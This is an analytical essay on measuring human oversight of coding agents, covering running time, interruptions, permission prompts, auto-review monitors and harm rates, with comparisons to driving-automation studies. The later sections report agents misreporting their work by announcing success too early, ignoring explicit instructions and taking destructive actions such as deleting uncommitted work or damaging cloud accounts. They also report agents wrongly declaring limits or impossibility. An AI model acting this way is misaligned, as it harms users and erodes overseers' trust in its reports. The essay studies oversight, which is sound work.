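Johnston and colleagues report the total time agents ran per person per day. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been averaging about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Their total had risen by nearly 88% since April 7, which implies about 38 hours then. Totals were much lower outside OpenAI, though the 99th percentile grew by about 25% among people on business plans and 50% among people on personal plans. The figures cover only accounts active that day and exclude turns run as part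 of a batch script.

These totals include overlapping turns and depend on the 30-minute limit for pauses. They count shorter pauses in full but exclude longer ones entirely, because those often come from agents waiting for input.

Suppose an agent works for five minutes, pauses, and then works for five more. The table compares the Codex rule with an alternative that counts the first 30 minutes of every pause.

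| What happens in the pause | Time the agent worked | Codex rule | First 30 minutes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It waits 25 minutes for approval | 10 minutes | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| It waits 35 minutes for approval | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| It runs a silent test for 35 minutes | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

Under the Codex rule, the measured running time drops from 35 minutes to 10 if the person takes ten minutes longer to answer. Cases like the silent test are probably rare, because one of the most common Codex tool calls in TraceLab waits on a command that is still running, and each such call breaks up the pause.

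Short waits are likely to be the larger problem, since they count as running time. Zhu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much time these waits add. For most Codex tool calls, they could compare the total time a call took with the time the command ran. The difference was 18.6% of the total and includes both waiting for approval and technical delays. Waiting for approval would therefore inflate the running time only modestly for these developers. It would matter more for people who approve every command by hand and are slow to notice the prompts.

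### Several agents at once

Johnston and colleagues also applied their 30-second rule for overlapping turns in different threads (separate conversations with the agent) to the week before June 11. Each person's figure is their highest number of overlapping turns during that week.

About two-thirds of the people outside OpenAI never had two agents running at once (67.4% on business plans and 63.9% on personal plans), and most of the others never had more than two. At OpenAI, only 10.7% stayed at one agent all week, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point.

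A weekly peak is the most agents a person ran at once that week, which can be well above what is normal for them. Someone who ran two agents together for a single minute on Tuesday is in the same group as someone who did so all week. The 30-second minimum can instead understate overlap, because a turn shorter than 30 seconds never counts as overlapping. If Codex turns are about as short as those in the other logs, the minimum excludes a large share of them. This seems reasonable if the aim is to find people who supervise several substantial jobs, since brief overlaps require little supervision.

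The number of agents running at a typical moment would be more useful for comparison with a driver, who has one car to watch. OpenAI could compute this from its existing timestamps by dividing each person's total agent running time by the clock time during which at least one agent was running.

The counts also miss any agents from other companies, and *TraceLab* suggests that using more than one company's agents may be common. Of its 43 developers, 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, so 16 must have used both. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a paper on recording what coding agents do, points out that standard tracing tools do not by default connect one developer's sessions in different products. If a developer ran one agent in Codex and another in Claude Code at the same time, each company would count only one.

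### Why none of this gives an engagement share

The median OpenAI employee's 2.5 hours of agent running time is 31% of an eight-hour day, close to the 32.5% of miles that drivers in Russell and colleagues' study covered with automation on. But the 31% is a ceiling, because nearly nine in ten employees had overlapping turns at some point that week. Some of the running may also have happened in the evening, and the log doesn't record how many hours the person worked that day.

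Anthropic's June report has a similar gap. It states that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using the tool, but it doesn't give the number of hours they work, so we can't tell whether this is half of their working week. Time spent using the tool is also not necessarily time when the agent is acting.

The session itself could also be the denominator, because the log records when it starts and ends, but the result depends heavily on how waits for the person are counted. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average session lasted 8.2 hours, because people leave sessions open overnight or for days, and the agent was acting for about 8% of that time. When the team counted at most one hour of each wait, the average session fell to 1.8 hours and the agent's share rose to about 36%, although the agent did the same 40 minutes of work. During the waits, the person might have been reading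 the agent's code, sitting in a meeting or sleeping.

The driving studies can show what share of driving was automated. Russell and colleagues' cars, for example, also recorded the 146,201 miles that people drove without both features on. An agent's log is more like a recorder that runs only while the driver has the automation on. It would time every automated stretch exactly, but nobody could tell from it whether those stretches were a tenth of the driving or nearly all of it.

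Zhu and colleagues' method probably comes closest to a solution. The log files are on the developer's own computer and cover more than one product, so they can show the minutes when at least one agent was acting. A record of when volunteers were using those same computers would give a rough denominator. With 43 developers, such a study would already be larger than most of the month-long driving trials.

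## Approvals, interruptions and corrections in usage logs

Agent logs leave out the rest of a person's working day, but they are much better at recording overrides. An interruption and the turn it ended are in the same file, so a researcher can easily count both, though classifying them is harder.

### Which events resemble a takeover

A person, the agent itself or an automated check can stop a piece of work, and each does so at a different point:

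| Event | Who starts it | When | Closest event in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a permission prompt or a plan | Person | Before the agent acts | Declining a lane change that the car proposes |
| Interrupting | Person | During a turn | A driver's takeover |
| Correcting, rejecting or reporting a failure | Person | Right after a turn | None |
| Undoing or discarding the output | Person | Hours or days later | None |
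| Stopping to ask | Agent | During a turn or at its end | A request to intervene |
| Blocking an action | Automated check | Before the agent acts | Automatic emergency braking, loosely |

Only the first four are overrides, because no person acts in the last two. Corrections and undoing have no driving counterpart, since a driver can't reject or reverse driving that the car has already done. An agent's question is like an alert for the driver to take the wheel, except that the agent can wait hours for an answer. The person may never find out that an automated check blocked a command, whereas a driver feels the car brake.

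A driver who takes over from an automated system has to drive, but a developer who interrupts an agent can type a new instruction and let it continue. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) therefore distinguishes interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user takes direct control of the task.

When an agent operates a web browser, the person can click on the same page. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each do ten set tasks and ten of their own choice with such an agent. People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves on the set tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 on the tasks they chose. They stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing or got stuck in a loop, when it ignored a preference, often one they hadn't stated (such as a brand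 of toothpaste), and when a page had a captcha or a menu it couldn't handle.

Guo and colleagues also calculate a handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent acts again. Some participants made short corrections and returned control, while others kept it until the task was done. The measure wrongly counts a person who only makes the last click as not having handed back control. Still, researchers could compute a similar rate from coding logs by checking whether another agent turn on the same task follows an interruption, which would show how many interruptions are really takeovers.

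### Interruptions and auto-approval among experienced users

Anthropic's February study compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without waiting for permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

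Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This seems plausible, and it means that part of the rise in interruptions may come from developers stopping commands they would once have refused at the prompt.

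The comparison has some weaknesses. It includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that much may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic also points out that the software asks for approval by default, so some of the shift may come from people changing a setting they never liked. It adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks. The technology news site The Decoder read the same results as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

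Experienced users may also have longer turns, with more actions to interrupt. In its June study, Anthropic found that a prompt led to about 5 agent actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If those figures applied to the new and experienced users in the February study, the interruption rate would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though the rate per turn nearly doubled. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task is not the same as time spent with the tool. Anthropic could show whether the rate per action falls by publishing interruptions per tool call.

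Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping:

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
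| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

At most about a third of interruptions are listed as responses to something the agent got wrong, and that group includes people supplying facts the agent couldn't have known. Another 19% are closer to a driver switching the automation off because the exit is coming up. The listed reasons leave out about a third of interruptions, so the true shares could be higher. Mistakes look more common in developers' own accounts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 65% gave the agent misunderstanding the task or heading the wrong way as a reason for intervening. That figure isn't directly comparable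 with the log shares, because it counts people who have ever had that reason rather than how often it comes up.

Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. This doesn't contradict the rise in interruptions, because the staff figure follows one company over several months in which the models improved, while the other figure compares users with different amounts of experience. The staff figure would also fall if people started splitting their work into shorter sessions.

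### Corrections after the turn

In the Claude Code sessions of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that it had failed. Both rates stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026, and people pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote more of it themselves.

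The 45.7% is a rough estimate. Logs mark interruptions explicitly, but a language model had to identify pushback from the text of the conversation. Its labels matched the human labels on 79 of 100 test messages, while two people labeling independently agreed on 85 of 90. If all 21 errors went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The 45.7% is probably too high as a measure of agent mistakes, because the model was instructed to count a change of requirements as a correction and to choose "pushback" when in doubt about a message containing words like "wrong" or "undo".

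The instructions also treat asking a question as normal progress, which could push the figure the other way. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an account of one project to speed up low-level code for graphics processors, sorts the 162 messages a person sent to the agents. Nineteen were corrections, and 12 of those were phrased as questions. A classifier that counted every question as normal progress would find 7 corrections, or 4% of the messages instead of 12%.

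Pushback also varied with the type of work, reaching 74% on prompts about the visual side of websites and apps, against 46% overall. This may be because a misplaced button is easier to notice than a mistake in a data-processing script. If so, a low correction rate in less visible work is weak evidence that the work is correct.

The override that comes last in the process is discarding the agent's work. Of the code that agents wrote in SWE-chat, 59.4% ended up in a commit. People deleted 29.8% before committing, and agents rewrote 8.1%, typically after the user had pushed back. In 92 of 100 audited deletions, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form. These figures exclude abandoned sessions and sessions in which people wrote all the committed code, so the share of agent code that goes unused is probably higher.

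People sometimes discard an agent's work for reasons other than its quality. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, summarizes a study by Peralta and colleagues of code changes that agents proposed and people reviewed. The team read 717 cases closely. Of the rejections, 35.7% happened because the agent failed and 31.2% for workflow reasons, such as another change having made the proposal redundant. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. These are the hardest to use, since a reviewer who closes a proposal without comment may have found a serious error or may never have opened it.

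### How often agents stop to ask

The two main sources disagree about whether agents stop to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt them. Anthropic found that Claude Code does, and that the gap widens as tasks get more complex. In Baumann and colleagues' Claude Code data, by contrast, the agent stopped to ask in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing, and people interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%.

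The choice of denominator can't explain this. Within each study, the agent's stops and the person's interruptions come from the same turns, so dividing both by tool calls or minutes wouldn't change which is more common. (Averaging over sessions instead of pooling turns could, but only if the two kinds of stop cluster in different sessions.) A change in the models is also an unlikely explanation, because the SWE-chat rates were steady from January, when Anthropic was still collecting its data.

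The user population might explain some of it. The most common type of user among SWE-chat's early adopters gives precise technical instructions and corrects details. These users give an agent less reason to ask questions and may interrupt it more.

The mix of tasks probably matters as well. In SWE-chat, agents stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns when the person wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the person wanted something explained or tested. Explanations and routine version-control tasks make up almost a third of SWE-chat prompts. But people also interrupt more when agents are writing code, so a mix with more coding would raise the rates of both questions and interruptions.

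The studies most likely differ because they count different things. Baumann and colleagues' example of an agent stopping to ask is a call to the Claude Code tool that presents a list of options. The dataset contains 8,601 such calls for about 229,000 prompts, or 3.8 per 100, which is close to the reported rate. Anthropic had Claude read the turns and judge why the agent had stopped. The reasons include needing test results or a password, which an agent could easily ask for in the last line of an ordinary message. A count of tool calls would miss such requests.

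Anyone could check this, because the SWE-chat sessions are public. A researcher would take the turns that ended normally, label those in which the agent finished by asking the person for something, and see whether the labeled turns outnumber the interruptions.

An agent's question is not always a sign of healthy caution. In the graphics-processor project, the agent asked the person 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current result or stop. It also stated 126 times that it had reached a limit or that something was impossible. According to *Ask, Don't Equip*, every large improvement came after the person asked a question that rejected such a limit or sent the agent to look somewhere else.

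### Permission prompts, plans and automated checks

People rarely refuse a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them in August. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a 93% approval rate for prompts, but two figures from company announcements aren't enough to establish a trend.

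Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate means that many people click without reading, but the rate can't show that by itself. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will also approve about 97. The best evidence that people miss dangerous requests comes from a test in which Anthropic planted one, and ordinary use includes no such test. The rate also covers only the prompts that still appear. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and many users have stored rules that approve common commands in advance. The rules should remove mostly routine commands, leaving a riskier set of prompts and making 97% look worse. But the people who switch the checks off are probably the least careful, so their absence should make it look better.

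The gap between 3% and 39% is easier to interpret. A plan is a short text that the person can compare with what they wanted, and there are usually several reasonable ways to do a job. Rejecting a plan may often just mean asking for a revision. So the 39% shows that the same users read and object when there is something worth deciding.

SWE-chat provides a rough check on Anthropic's figure of 39%. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to submit a plan, although plan submissions make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, or roughly 7,000 to 10,000 turns, depending on whether one counts only Claude Code prompts or all prompts. Taking 14.7% of those gives about 1,000 to 1,500 stopped plans. Agents submitted 2,966 plans, so users stopped between a third and a half of them, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure. About one in seven interruptions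 in SWE-chat is therefore a refused plan. These cases are very different from a driver's takeover, because the agent had not yet changed anything.

Automated checks are now replacing many of the prompts. Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the person, reviews actions. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to continue. Control returns to the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, an agent that receives a refusal must find a substantially safer route or stop and ask the user.

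The companies publish their own figures on how often these checks refuse:

- Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the check in Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. They add that some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.
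- OpenAI reports that its check approved 99.1% of the requests to go beyond the agent's normal limits in a sample of its own staff's Codex sessions from March 2026. Counting the actions that needed no review, 99.93% went ahead.
- Anthropic tested its check on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each check covers a different selection of actions. Claude Code's check skips file reads and edits inside the project folder. Only about 8% of Codex actions reached the reviewer, judging by OpenAI's two figures (0.07% of all actions refused, divided by 0.9% of reviewed ones). A product that sent more harmless actions to its reviewer would have a lower refusal rate without being more permissive. Cursor's 4% also doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

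Refusals by people will drop in August 2026 as approval prompts disappear, causing a break in the year's data. The drop won't be evidence of how closely people are watching.

### Closer supervision or worse output

If override rates rise, it could be because people are watching more closely or because agents are making more mistakes. Leaving aside overrides that have nothing to do with errors, the rate depends on both:

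*Overrides per 100 turns = errors per 100 turns × share of errors that the person catches*

Suppose an agent makes an error in 10 of every 100 turns and the user catches half of them, which gives 5 overrides. The rate could rise to 9 because the user now catches 90% of the errors, leaving 1 uncaught, or because the agent now makes 18 errors and the user still catches half, leaving 9 uncaught. The override rate is the same, so a researcher has to count the uncaught errors to tell the two cases apart.

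One way to do this is to have experts review a random sample of turns that the user left alone, much as driving researchers use a baseline sample of ordinary moments. Such a review is expensive, and the experts may also miss silent defects. None of the usage studies included one. Anthropic interprets the rise from 5% to 9% as a sign of active monitoring, and it may well be right, but its data fit both cases.

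Another approach is to keep the person constant and change the agent. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded sessions into tasks in which a language model plays the user, and counts how much correction each agent needs. Because the simulated user stays the same, differences in correction depend mainly on the agent. *SWE-WhatIf* tests whether a simulated user responds to better work. It replayed 89 sessions with two versions of the same agent, one instructed to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to and one instructed to repeat them. It scored each replay by the share of goals met, adjusted for how many messages the simulated user had to send. The version that avoided the actions did better in 52 sessions, worse in 23 and tied in 14.

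Testing with simulated users can detect differences in output quality, though it misses them fairly often. It can't measure supervision, because a simulated user responds to every turn and never gets bored or steps away.

The remaining option is to compare similar sessions by real users. In its June study, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month. Users who seemed to be novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A low override rate can therefore also come from people who gave up.

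These ratings can't be reused to explain override rates. The model that rated expertise based its ratings partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and the model that looked for signs of failure counted user pushback as one. If the ratings were used to test whether experts override more, or whether overrides go with failure, overrides would be part of both measures being compared. Quality has to be measured some other way, such as by bugs reported weeks later.

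In SWE-chat, the share of agent code that reached a commit rose from 44.3% to 59.4% between the April and September releases, while the rate of pushback barely changed. Agents may have improved while people became more demanding or gave them harder work. But the number of repositories more than tripled over the same period, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the change may also come from different people using different agents.

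## Harm rates and what they are divided by

Overrides are only indirect evidence of harm. Researchers can count harmful events directly, but those counts also need to be divided by exposure, because a list of incidents grows when people use agents more and when companies publish more.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public sources, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three come from one OpenAI blog post. Thirteen concern one model, Mythos Preview. Ranking companies by these counts would make the one that disclosed the most appear to have the most dangerous agents.

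US crash reporting has the same gap. In 2021, NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report severe crashes involving partial automation, but it didn't ask for the miles driven with the automation on. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) points out that researchers can't calculate crash rates from these reports. Police records don't fill the gap, because they don't note whether the automation was on.

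### How road type distorted a crash rate

Tesla publishes crash rates per mile. In its reports for mid-2018 to early 2021, cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than cars whose drivers had only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, found that most of this gap came from where people used Autopilot. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of the other miles. In a large national naturalistic study, drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

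In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's overall rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If 93% of those miles were on freeways and other roads are 2.01 times as risky, the rate must have been about 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Nationally, only 28% of miles are on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would have been 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or about 38.6. The same calculation raises the comparison rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, because those miles were already close to the national mix. The correction reduces Autopilot's advantage from 51% to 22%.

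Adjusting for road mix reduces Autopilot's average advantage over all 11 quarters from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot comes out worse. The 10% is rough because the road mix comes from 28 cars driven largely around Boston. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving the freeway, so some of the riskier moments count as manual driving.

The comparison group can change too. In January 2023, Tesla revised its old reports and merged all driving without Autopilot into one category. In the 2024 note, Goodall shows that the rate for the first quarter of 2021 became 101.6, almost the same as the old rate for cars with no active safety features running (102.2). This is odd because automatic emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive. The revision made Autopilot look almost five times as safe as the alternative, up from about twice as safe.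 Goodall suggests that Tesla may have left out some data, but couldn't establish the reason.

### Irreversible actions per tool call

Anthropic estimates that about 8,000 (0.8%) of the 998,481 tool calls it sampled from its API appear irreversible. These calls are opportunities for harm but aren't necessarily harmful, since an email to a customer is irreversible even if nothing is wrong with it. Claude judged each call from its context and couldn't always tell real use from testing. Anthropic believes several of the riskiest groups of calls were security evaluations.

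Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to long tasks, which can hide how many tasks include an irreversible action. Suppose agents do 50 coding tasks of 120 calls each, with no irreversible calls, and 50 customer service tasks of 5 calls each. Each customer service task includes one irreversible call, which sends an email. Then 50 of the 6,250 calls are irreversible, a rate of 0.8%, but half of the tasks include an irreversible action. Each coding task in this example counts 24 times as much as each customer service task. In Anthropic's sample, nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

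Anthropic can't reliably group API requests into sessions, so it can't calculate the rate per task or tell whether the 8,000 calls came from a few agents that send emails all day or from many agents that each made a few.

### Vulnerabilities per line of code

Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings in the changed files. They found 0.12 new warnings per 1,000 added lines when people wrote all the code, 0.15 when people and agents both contributed, and 0.47 when the agent wrote at least 99% of it.

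The type of project may matter here as much as the type of road did for Tesla. A third of the new warnings came from a single rule about configuration files for GitHub's automation service, and another 13% from a rule about file paths in JavaScript. People may tend to let agents write everything in new web projects, which would have more warnings whoever wrote the code. Comparing commits that change the same type of file in the same repository would correct for much of this.

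The line counts are also suspicious. The rate across all commits was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate of 0.12. For the average to be that low, the almost wholly agent-written commits must have contributed at most about 6% of the lines, although they come from 41% of the sessions. The human-only commits must have contributed at least half, from 25% of the sessions. If many of the human-only lines come from automatically generated files or copied libraries, they add to the denominator and probably add few warnings, so the rate for code that people typed would be higher than 0.12.

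The denominator can also make agents look better than they are. If an agent needs 300 lines for a feature that a person would write in 100, and its harm rate per line is four times the person's, then its harm rate per feature is about 12 times the person's.

### Serious harm per flagged session

In its announcement making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared serious harm with and without it. The company examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 irreversible harm to the whole company. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained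 an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so the harm rate across all sessions also depends on how often the pipeline flags each kind. If there were 100,000 sessions of each kind and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be harmful, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The ranking reverses if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4).

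The direction of this effect is hard to guess. Sessions in auto mode probably run longer and so give the pipeline more to flag, but the extra length would also make auto mode look better per action than per session. Users had to choose auto mode at the time, so they may also have been doing different work. The announcement doesn't give the flagging rate for each mode, which would show whether the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more often.

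### Complaints per turn and per session

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 public repositories. Of the sessions, 5,785 came from the April release of SWE-chat and the rest from developers who exported them with the logging tool SpecStory. A language model read each session and recorded every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, with quotations as evidence. A second pass removed records the conversation didn't support, reducing the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine.

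Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes and misread what the developer wanted in 27%. In 23% they misreported their own work, typically by announcing success too early. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work.

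The 90.5% is a share of complaints, so it would fall if agents got better at reading requests, even if they did no more damage than before. Dividing by sessions avoids this and gives about 6.7 damaging episodes per 100 sessions, and one that was hard to reverse per 1,900 sessions. But severity was the hardest thing to label. The model matched the experts' final judgment in 64 of 100 cases, and the experts had initially agreed with each other in 71. When the team reran 500 sessions with a second model, the share of hard-to-reverse episodes stayed below 2%, but a share just under 2% would still mean about 300 such episodes instead of 11.

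The choice of denominator also affects how agents built into a code editor compare with agents that run in a terminal. The first row of the table gives Tang and colleagues' published rate, and the other two rows are calculated from their percentages and session counts.

| | Code editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per 100 user turns | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Episodes per 100 sessions | 85 | 68 |
| Episodes that damaged external systems, per 1,000 sessions | 1.2 | 4.1 |

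Terminal agents look 2.6 times as reliable per turn as agents in editors, but only slightly more reliable per session, because terminal sessions have more turns. They look more than three times as bad for damage to external systems, such as a live cloud service, but that comparison is based on only about 15 episodes in editors and 34 in terminals.

All of these figures depend on developers noticing a problem and writing about it in the chat, so Tang and colleagues can't count mistakes that developers never found or fixed by hand without mentioning them. People who delegate larger jobs from a terminal may also watch less closely, which alone would lower complaints per turn.

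*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organization Transluce, applies detailed judging criteria to 8,600 real transcripts, rather than relying on complaints, to find agents that misbehave, for example by overselling their success. Baumann and colleagues report that it found overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Tang and colleagues' figures work out to about 18 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting per 100 sessions. Both rates are per session, so the tenfold gap probably comes mostly from what each team counts. Tang and colleagues include honest mistakes about whether a fix worked, and they can count several episodes in one session.

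### Comparing harmful moments with ordinary ones

Driving researchers often start from dangerous events and compare them with ordinary moments, as Klauer and colleagues did with the 100-Car data, instead of calculating a rate for each condition. *Epidemiological Study Designs Applied to Driving Safety* (2018) traces this approach to medicine, where researchers compare the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. In driving, a crash takes the place of the disease, and the exposure is something like using a phone.

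For agents, the event would be a harmful action and the exposure would be that nobody was attending to the agent at the time. A research team would collect confirmed harmful actions, draw a baseline sample of random moments from the agents' running time, and record for each whether anyone was attending. An invented result might look like this:

| | Nobody attending | Someone attending | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
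| Harmful actions | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Baseline moments | 200 | 200 | 1 |

The odds ratio is 3 ÷ 1 = 3. From the harmful actions alone, we would know only that 75% happened while nobody was attending. If people had also been absent for 300 of the 400 baseline moments, the odds ratio would be 1, showing no link between absence and harm.

Because the baseline is a random sample of running time, the odds ratio also estimates how many times higher the hourly rate of harm is in unattended hours than in attended ones. If the agents ran for 10,000 hours in total, the baseline implies 5,000 unattended hours with 30 harmful actions and 5,000 attended hours with 10. The rates are then 6 and 2 harmful actions per 1,000 hours, a ratio of 3. With only 40 harmful actions, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.4 to 6.3.

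The choice of baseline unit matters as much here as it does for rates. Agents may make more tool calls per minute when nobody is there, since they don't have to wait for approvals. Suppose the team drew 400 random tool calls instead of 400 random moments, and 300 of those calls were unattended. The odds ratio would be 1. Unattended agents would be three times as dangerous per hour but no more dangerous per action.

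Collecting 40 harmful actions would also take about 75,000 sessions, at a rate of one hard-to-reverse episode per 1,900 sessions. Driving researchers long had the same problem and included near-crashes to get enough events. In *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, Dingus, Guo and colleagues had 905 crashes with injury or property damage, which they believe allowed the first direct analysis of causes from crashes alone.

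The agent equivalent of a near-crash would be a harmful action that a person or an automated check stopped just in time. People can only stop an action if they are paying attention, so counting the actions they stopped would make attended work look more dangerous than it is. Actions blocked by an automated check don't have this problem, because the check runs whether or not anyone is paying attention.

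People also choose when to leave agents alone. They may walk away from routine jobs and stay for risky ones, which would hide some of the danger of being absent. A case-crossover design reduces this problem by comparing each event with other moments from the same person. NHTSA published a reanalysis of the 100-Car data that used this design and found a smaller effect of looking away than the original study did. For agents, the comparison moments could come from the same developer using the same permission mode on a similar task.

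### Harm that surfaces weeks later

A car's sensors record a crash immediately, but an agent that deletes a backup may cause no visible trouble until a disk fails a month later. In one case that Tang and colleagues describe, an agent's changes to a cloud configuration destroyed existing user accounts, and the developer complained in the same session. Because their method analyzes each session separately, the original session would have looked harmless if the developer had found the loss later and complained elsewhere.

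This kind of gap can bias the odds ratio, because harm probably goes unnoticed for longer when nobody was attending. If the 30 unattended harmful actions in the example were only half the real number, the true odds ratio would be 6.

To include late harm, a study must be able to trace it back to the action that caused it. For a bug, that means going from the faulty line to the commit that introduced it, then to the session and the turn. SWE-chat has much of the data needed, because the logging tool links sessions to commits and records which lines the agent wrote. But Baumann and colleagues could match sessions to committed lines unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases, and the link may be lost when somebody later moves or rewrites the code. For emails or database changes, the mail server or database would have to store an identifier for the agent's session.

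The team also has to keep its records of attention for the whole follow-up period. Nobody knows in advance which minutes will matter, so saving only the recordings around flagged events would lose those needed to study harm that appears later. Every session needs the same length of follow-up, such as 90 days, because recent sessions have had less time for harm to appear and would otherwise look safer.

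Finally, someone has to decide whether the agent caused the harm. Tang and colleagues' model couldn't determine the cause of 27% of episodes from the conversation alone, and causes will often be harder to trace after weeks have passed. Reviewers should decide without knowing whether anyone was monitoring the agent, since they might be quicker to blame an agent that ran alone.

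## Where people look while an agent works and when they review its output

To compare harmful moments with ordinary ones, researchers would need to know whether anyone was paying attention, and agent logs don't record that. They would also have to measure how people watch the agent work separately from how they review its output.

Developers themselves distinguish watching an agent work from reviewing its output. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents on their own projects for up to about 40 minutes, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised. The researchers started from a standard account of how people supervise machines such as autopilots, which has a single "monitor" stage for both observing the machine and judging its finished work. The developers split this stage into monitoring, waiting and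 reviewing. While waiting, they turned to other agents, other work or YouTube, and some alternated between monitoring and waiting during one run.

Park and colleagues also looked for passages about supervision in 30 Reddit threads where developers discussed coding agents. They found 366 about reviewing, 74 about waiting and 73 about monitoring. These counts don't measure the time spent on each activity, since people may write most about what they find hardest, but they suggest that a study that only records people watching agents would miss much of the supervision.

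### Waiting while the agent runs

The best data on waiting come from *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Sixteen regular agent users at a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web tools. For one of the two tasks, the agent's page also had a side chat called Sidecar, which could answer questions about the running job, list choices the agent had made and suggest ideas to explore. The researchers asked participants to spend the waits as they normally would, and software logged when they left the agent's tab.

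| | Without side chat | With side chat |
|---|---|---|
| Waits logged | 56 | 63 |
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
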